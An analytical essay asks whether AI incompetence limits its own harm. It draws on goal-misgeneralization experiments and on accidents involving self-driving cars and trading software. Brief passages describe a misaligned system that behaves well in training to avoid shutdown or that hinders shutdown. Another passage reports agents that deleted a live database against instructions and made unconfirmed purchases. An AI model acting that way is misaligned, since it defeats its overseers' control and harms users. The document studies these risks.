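# Does harmful incompetence in high-stakes systems refute the claim that AI incompetence limits itself?

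## Two kinds of failure and the claim that incompetence limits itself

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of the literature distinguishes a system that fails because it cannot do its task from one that skilfully pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Alignment researchers generally consider the second kind of failure more dangerous. This is partly because of a belief, more often implied than argued, that somebody will switch off an incompetent system before it does much harm. The obvious objection is that incompetent systems have already killed people and destroyed fortunes after people put them in control of vehicles, trades, medical treatment or weapons. Defenders of the belief reply that the control people had given these systems limited the harm, whereas a capable system with a wrong goal could gain more control for itself.

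### Two ways to fail in a new situation

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the system over many examples or attempts to improve its score. Once the system is deployed and people start using it, the situations it encounters rarely match those it trained on. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. A system may cope well with the shift, but when it does not, it can fail in two ways.

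In a *capability failure*, the system does badly in the new situation because it lacks the skill or knowledge to do what its designers intended. In *goal misgeneralization*, the system keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the system's behaviour amount to doing some other task well. The system need not represent that task internally or want anything.

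The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin as well and carried on to the end of the level. It could still play the game, but going right no longer reliably earned the reward as it had in training.

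The researchers tested the "go right" interpretation by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it kept going. Shah and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with their own agent and then made the coin invisible. The score barely changed, which suggests that the agent had been picking up coins only when it happened to run into them. The coin perhaps had some influence on the original agent, which missed it somewhat less often than a player that ignored it would have.

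Langosco and colleagues made the agent much better at going to the coin by placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a few such levels matter. Training can penalise a wrong goal only in levels where that goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. Let α be the share of these revealing levels in training, let scores run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest acceptable shortfall from the best possible average score in training. An agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere can lose at most 1 point in each revealing level and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the agent can still count as well trained. If revealing levels make up a share β of deployment, and following the wrong goal can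 lose the agent more than C points in each, its average shortfall in deployment can exceed β × C. The theorem shows only that such an agent can exist, not how often training will produce one.

CoinRun has capability failures too. Sometimes the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Shah and colleagues describe a three-dimensional game that shows the contrast more clearly. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it does not know at the start. It gains points for each correct visit and loses points for each wrong one. In training, a partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers then turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead left the view alone and swapped the partner for one that visited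 the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed. It steered around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards.

The scores are the closest these experiments come to comparing harm directly. An agent that did nothing or moved at random usually scored 0 or 1, while one that followed the misleading partner scored far below zero. Shah and colleagues conclude that coherent behaviour can have a "higher impact" than random failure and can therefore do significantly more harm.

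That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is narrower than it looks. CoinRun shows that the two failures are different, but it cannot support the conclusion, because an agent that dies on the way and an agent that runs past the coin both score nothing. In the sphere game the competent failure was worse, but partly because of how the game was set up. An agent lost no points for standing still and lost points for wrong visits, and the experimenters had supplied a partner that chose about the worst order available. Game designers can decide that a stuck agent does no damage, but a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash.

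### Where the claim comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a version of this distinction in 2018, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues begin their account of goal misgeneralization with his work. Christiano called a failure "benign" when a system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle something new, and "malign" when it keeps behaving competently but pursues an unintended goal. Only malign failures, in his account, systematically work against human values. A benign failure could still be very large, and he allowed that in high-stakes situations such failures might even threaten human survival.

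A year later, Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, drew the distinction as two axes, roughly capability and alignment. Researchers usually treat robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working under distribution shift, as a single quantity. With two axes, a system can either break or competently achieve something other than its objective. Mikulik judged competent pursuit of the wrong objective "in general more dangerous", since a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore sometimes worse, and Mikulik wrote that for some systems people might prefer total confusion in new situations to continued competence with the wrong aim. A commenter on the note wrote that capability failures seemed "much more benign" and might go away as systems grew larger, while alignment failures would get worse.

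Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" than capability failures because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", a phrase for which they cite earlier theoretical work. Capability failures, they wrote, carry only the risk of "accidents due to incompetence". They don't estimate how bad such accidents could be or set a limit on them, and accidents can range from a dropped cup to a reactor fire.

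None of these authors calls incompetence self-limiting. The term summarizes a view they hold to different degrees, and it is stronger than anything they wrote. The strong form is still worth testing because it is the one that would justify giving less attention to incompetence, and because the cautious form easily turns into it, as the commenter's remark shows. The commenter argued, in effect, that knowing whether a failure is one of capability or alignment tells researchers which problems deserve their effort.

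The documented record gives some reason to hesitate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, found little sign that goal misgeneralization was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, but added that more capable systems could misgeneralize in ways that weaker ones cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the coin experiment in a chapter on loss of control, which is mostly about scenarios that have not happened. A separate chapter on ordinary unreliability describes medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses that have happened.

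### The four parts of the claim, and the objection

Stated in full, the self-limiting claim is that harm from incompetence stays small for four reasons:

1. A failing system achieves little. Large effects on the world usually take skill, and a system that has lost its bearings has lost the use of its skill.
2. Its failure shows. Erratic behaviour looks wrong to the people around it.
3. Somebody soon stops it. This takes more than noticing, since a person or an automatic safeguard needs the means and the time to act.
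4. It does not work against correction. A confused system does not hide its fault or try to keep itself running.

The support for these claims is uneven. The scores in the sphere game bear on how much a failing system achieves, and Mikulik's remark about shutdown bears on resistance. Shah and colleagues also describe an imagined system that pursues a wrong goal but behaves perfectly throughout training, because it knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Such a system would deliberately make itself hard to notice. A merely incompetent system would have no such plan, but that does not make its incompetence easy to notice. The authors mostly assume that it is easy to notice, and that a failure can be stopped in time once someone notices it.

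The claim can also hold when some of its parts are false. If a system can do hardly any damage however long it runs, nobody needs to stop it quickly. If it does damage fast but a safeguard stops it sooner, the harm also stays small. So one accident in which a fault went unnoticed for months does not by itself refute the claim. A counterexample must be a case in which the harm grew large before people or safeguards stopped it.

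The objection is that such counterexamples are common, and that whether incompetence limits itself depends on the *deployment context*, meaning what a system is connected to, what it is allowed to do, and the safeguards and people around it. A driving system that misreads an obstacle needs no skill to kill someone, because the car already has the mass and the speed. A trading program can ruin its owner because it sends orders well even when the orders make no sense. When a diagnostic system makes a plausible error, the doctor has nothing odd to notice. If these descriptions are right, a failing system can still have large effects, its failure may not be visible, and people may stop it late or not at all.

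The objection does not refute the fourth part of the claim. It can be made without assuming that a faulty car acts to preserve its fault. A simple controller can undo an operator's correction by repeating the same wrong command, which may be lethal, but the controller does not adapt to what the operator tries next. Defenders of the claim rely mostly on this difference.

The objection is stronger for newer systems called AI agents, which take actions through software tools instead of only producing text for a person to read. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, failures of agents can do more harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a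 purchase without asking the user for the required confirmation. It is debatable whether disobeying an instruction counts as a lack of skill, but the timing matters for the self-limiting claim because a deletion is complete before anyone can object to it.

The same researchers provide evidence against the hope that capability failures will fade as systems improve. They tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. They measured how consistently each model behaved when it repeated a task, how well it withstood small changes, and whether its stated confidence matched its results. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Agents have advanced since those tests, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, people will probably give more work to a system that succeeds more often, and each remaining failure can then affect more.

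### A rough expression for harm

A simple expression makes it easier to compare accidents as different as a car crash and a trading loss:

harm ≈ rate of damage × time to stop, and harm ≤ exposure

The *rate of damage* is how much a failure destroys per unit of time. The *time to stop* runs from the start of the failure until a person or a safeguard ends it, so it includes the time before anyone notices. *Exposure* is the most that can be lost through what the system controls, such as the people near a car or the capital behind a trading program.

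If a faulty program loses $2 million a minute and its owner has $50 million at risk, stopping it after five minutes limits the loss to $10 million. After 25 minutes the money is gone, and stopping the program saves nothing. The time people have to intervene is therefore the amount at risk divided by the rate of loss. For a diagnostic tool that harms one patient in a thousand, it may be years. For a car about to hit a pedestrian, it may be under a second, which is too short for a person to react however obvious the failure is.

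In these terms, "a failing system achieves little" means that the rate is low. Noticing the failure and stopping the system keep the time short, and a system that doesn't resist does nothing deliberate to lengthen it. None of the four parts covers exposure, which is a surprising omission because only exposure caps the harm whatever else goes wrong.

The expression is an aid to comparison, not a law. Rates can change during a failure. A fault that spreads to connected systems increases the exposure, and nobody may know the true exposure until afterwards. Deaths and dollars also can't be measured on the same scale. The expression covers only the severity of a failure already under way, not how often failures occur. Rabanser and colleagues use a related formula from classical risk analysis that includes both, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity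 of the breach. They also give a good reason to keep frequency and severity separate. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a respectable average score.

Operators largely decide a system's exposure when they choose where to deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the processes are that the system touches, what resources and channels it can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. A blundering system with access to a power grid can reach the same grid as a scheming one. But defenders of the claim argue that the blundering system is confined to what its operators connected, while a capable system with a wrong goal might raise its own exposure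 by gaining access that nobody gave it, and might also take longer to stop. How much this confinement limits the harm depends on what operators choose to connect, and the report warns that competition may push them to spend less on limiting access and permissions.

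## Vehicles and harm done before anyone can step in

The self-limiting claim depends on somebody having time to stop a failing system. On a city street, there may be only a few seconds between a car's first error and an irreversible injury. Those seconds are documented in unusual detail for two accidents with automated cars, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Both accidents also exposed faults that remained afterward. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, and the companies took between one day and more than three weeks to get the other cars off the road.

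### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at 39 mph hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber was testing experimental driving software in the car on a regular route, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph:

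| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
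| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The employee takes the steering wheel |

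The sensors detected her in good time, from about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated an unknown object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As she walked across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

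The braking rules added another second of delay. Uber had limited the software to braking at 0.71 g, about three-quarters of the maximum possible for the car on that road. If avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and the pause gave the employee a chance to take over, though no alarm sounded when it began. The car covered about 60 feet during the pause. Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. These faults, whether described as a lack of skill or a badly set objective, left the car travelling at almost full speed.

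The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. This supports the self-limiting claim to some extent, since a person could have stopped the failure.

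But the same investigation gives reasons to doubt that people will reliably do so. The NTSB cites research showing that humans are very poor at watching automation for faults, and get worse as the faults become rarer. This employee had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who followed that rule would have spent part of those two to four seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself.

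An automatic safeguard might have acted in time. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during tests because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also removed a second employee from its test cars about five months before the crash. The remaining employee braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped 189 feet past the point of impact.

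### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with nobody inside dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis. The woman had been crossing at an intersection against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. It filed Exponent's findings with a Californian regulator, along with a law firm's report on how the company had behaved (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from the two documents and judged the company more harshly. He advises readers to assume that both documents give the version most favourable to Cruise.

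The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software had already predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility, and the car continued at about 18 mph. The software then tracked her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, 21.5 feet ahead of it. About half a second later, the software detected that something was occupying the road and ordered the car to brake. The car was still moving at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

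Exponent concluded that this impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's report that braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The two positions are compatible because a computer can react faster than a person. The first impact is therefore weak evidence of incompetence by human standards, and what the car did next is much stronger evidence.

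The car's front wheel ran over her, and 1.78 seconds after the impact the car stopped with her underneath. It moved off again 0.05 seconds later. Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on the point of contact. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it, when the woman was so close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. It wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move, but the software didn't recognise the position as a stopping place because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map.

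The car dragged the woman for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. At 3.8 seconds one of its wheels spun because her body was resisting the movement. At 5.8 seconds the mismatch between the wheels triggered a fault state that brought the car to a stop at 8.8 seconds. Without that fault, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. The failure limited itself in a sense, but only because her body interfered with the wheels, since the software never identified a person under the car.

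Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. People therefore noticed the failure almost at once, but too late to stop the car from starting to pull over. Koopman argues that it should not have moved again without their approval. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured automatic pull-overs because earlier robotaxis had angered the public by stopping and blocking streets, in which case an attempt to fix that problem helped cause a worse one.

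Few people were exposed in either accident. A car can hurt only the people in or near it, so neither car could have killed hundreds. That limit comes from the car's physical reach, not its incompetence, and one mistake was enough for the Tempe car to kill the person in front of it.

### The same fault in every car

Unlike a human driver's lapse, which is limited to one car, the Cruise defect was in the company's whole fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected units, 100% of them with the defect. The software dated back to October 2021, so the cars may have been driving with the fault for two years before this crash revealed it.

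More testing of the same kind would probably not have found the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, would recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the accident happened. At the estimated rate, the expected number of such collisions over that distance was about 0.05 to 0.5, so the most likely number was zero. As fleets grow, faults too rare to show up in testing begin to cause accidents regularly. A fleet driving 10 million miles a week would have a collision like this every one to ten weeks, on average.

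A fault like this usually causes harm in one car at a time, because each car encounters the triggering situation separately. This gives people time after the first accident to protect everyone else. Uber stopped road testing at all its sites the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car.

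Cruise took longer to act. Its chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event, and the fleet kept operating. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. The fix was simpler. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a software update that would have kept the car still. A robotaxi "recall" is usually an update like this, so no car has to go back to a garage.

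Part of the delay came from how Cruise dealt with regulators. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, yet the company did not raise it in its first meetings with regulators. The law firm found that staff had tried to show the full video over poor internet connections and had stayed silent when it froze. It concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, though there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. This complicates one part of the self-limiting claim, that a confused system does not work against correction. The software did nothing to hide its fault, but the company had a reputation to protect, and its reticence made the fault harder to correct.

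### Recalls and stalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the largest recent test of these fleet-wide remedies. It was expanding into 15 American cities by August 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes its cars repeatedly encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

Waymo's recall of its self-driving software may not have worked. Its cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The company recalled the software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the correction on 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, began examining the remedy on 6 November 2026. The agency said most of the reported incidents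 had happened after the correction was in place. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Still, a fix that leaves the fault active can mislead people into thinking they have already stopped the failure.

Waymo's cars also had problems on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had entered closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. All the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV's reasons were that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called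 the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that Waymo filed two more recalls days after the ban. They covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 times that cars entered closed lanes. The company was keeping its cars off freeways while it had no final fix for that problem.

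Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, which makes this the best case so far for the claim that AI incompetence limits itself. The errors were visible, and a regulator restricted what the cars could do before anyone got hurt. The lack of injuries may have been partly luck, since lanes often close because people are working in them. The regulator also acted only after seeing the error several times, a delay that was acceptable only because the first few errors did no damage.

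Other failures affected many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* puts the number of stuck cars in the dozens and mentions no injuries. Before heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet. It then paused the whole service, but two cars still got stuck (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

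When a self-driving car's software can't handle a situation, stopping is usually safer than driving on, and in these cases it kept the harm low. But stopping causes problems when dozens of cars do it on the same streets, and Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews. The stalls also show that one event can set off the same failure across a fleet at once. If such an event made the cars keep driving when they should stop, a recall after the first injury would come too late to prevent others.

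### How often automated cars crash

None of this shows that automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), the best-known comparison, is by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and covers driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. It takes crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, divides them by the distance Waymo's cars had driven, and compares the result with human crash rates for the same areas, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (uncertainty range 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians were also significantly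 rarer.

The comparison has limits beyond its authorship. Human drivers don't report every crash, so the human rate is partly an estimate. Deaths are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles. The data end before the expansion and the freeway recalls of 2026, and the result applies only to Waymo.

Crash counts can also be a poor guide to the worst failures. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. These incidents did little to reveal that the software could not predict the path of a woman walking across the road. Cruise described the San Francisco accident as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

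A low crash rate matters a great deal for deciding whether to allow these cars on the road. It matters less for deciding whether incompetence limits itself, because it measures how rarely cars crash, not how well people contain a failure once it has begun. It also reflects the software and roads in use when the miles were driven. Waymo's good record on city streets could not have revealed a fault that appears only at a closed freeway lane, and every car the company sent onto freeways had that fault.

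## Errors that spread through markets and connected infrastructure

Software that trades shares or runs a data centre is not limited by physical reach, as a car is, and a small fault in it can cause a large loss in two ways. First, a program can repeat a mistake a thousand times a second and lose a fortune while its operators are still working out what is wrong. Second, the parts of a system can be tightly coupled, meaning they depend on each other so closely that a failure in one spreads to the rest before anybody can separate them. A failure in one component that causes failures in connected components is called a *cascade*.

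In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults will occasionally combine into a serious accident in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds a part that can interact with the others.

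Other researchers objected that some organisations of this kind, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run for years with very few serious accidents. The theory is also hard to test, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure complexity or coupling. But it points to a gap in the self-limiting claim, because operators may see at once that something is wrong and still not know what to switch off.

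### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American stock markets, settled its case against the firm.

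The mistake affected SMARS, a program that received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. Knight stopped using a SMARS feature named Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

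In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

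The defective code received 212 customer orders. From these, SMARS generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, which is almost 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

Knight's staff had chances to catch the error. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff noticed the failure almost immediately at the opening, when they saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the account collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell which one was responsible. Their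 monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

In one attempt at a repair, Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders began to activate it. This spread the failure from one server to eight, whereas the self-limiting claim assumes that human intervention shortens a failure. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so its technicians tried to diagnose the system while it was still trading.

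The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute ($460 million over 45 minutes). At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The actual rate probably varied, because the failed repair activated more faulty code partway through. The first five minutes may therefore have cost less than the average, in which case stopping then would have saved even more.

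An automatic limit could have taken effect far sooner than any person could have responded. Knight had set a $2 million limit on total positions in the account where the unwanted trades collected, but no software enforced it. The trades built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

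Knight's accident mainly shows how quickly a software error can do damage. The loss came from one firm's software repeating one mistake, without a chain of failures at other firms. The trades did affect other investors, some of whom got worse prices and some better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Ordinary care could have prevented Knight's failure, so it was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense either. The SEC found that double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it had responded by fixing only that one system. A federal rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. The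 SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

### The Flash Crash, May 2010

Knight's router malfunctioned, but a program can also help cause a market crash while doing exactly what its user asked. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. It then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly and closed 348 points down. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

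The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $50,000 that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them. It used a program that set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A seller who makes up a small share of the trading should not overwhelm the buyers as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of them, but that afternoon it did not.

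Many of the early buyers were probably high-frequency trading firms, which trade very rapidly by computer and avoid building up large holdings. They soon began reselling the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total volume. The fund's program sold a fixed share of the volume, so it sold faster as the volume rose. The high-frequency firms then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. The fund's sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same fund, which combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, had needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

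At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter and change orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied records of individual trades, also recommended wider use of short pauses. The timing fits the view that the pause helped, though nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without it.

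It is less clear how much the fund's program was to blame. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net total of more than 80,000 that it and similar long-term sellers sold. It also kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. In 2015 American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he did not intend to carry out. None of these explanations requires a program to have malfunctioned. The programs followed their instructions, and the danger came from how they interacted, so the crash fits Perrow's theory much better than Knight's accident does.

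The trouble then spread from the index to individual shares, and safeguards helped to spread it. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far. This was prudent for each firm, but when many paused at once and some then left the market, too few buyers remained. For some sell orders, the only bids left were "stub quotes", token prices far from the market that dealers post because they must quote continuously. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

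A five-second pause in all E-mini trading probably helped to end its price fall, while separate pauses by many firms deepened the falls in individual shares. Stopping a system can therefore be unsafe when other systems need it to keep running.

Most of the damage was reversible. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. Defenders of the self-limiting claim can fairly count this in their favour, but it was possible only because a trade, unlike a collision, can be cancelled.

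### Circuit breakers

The American stock market already had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price movement, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger the market-wide ones. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The market-wide thresholds are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A 7% or 13% fall halts trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day (Sidley, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, 2020). During the hour after the stock market closes, the Chicago exchange also pauses index futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour.

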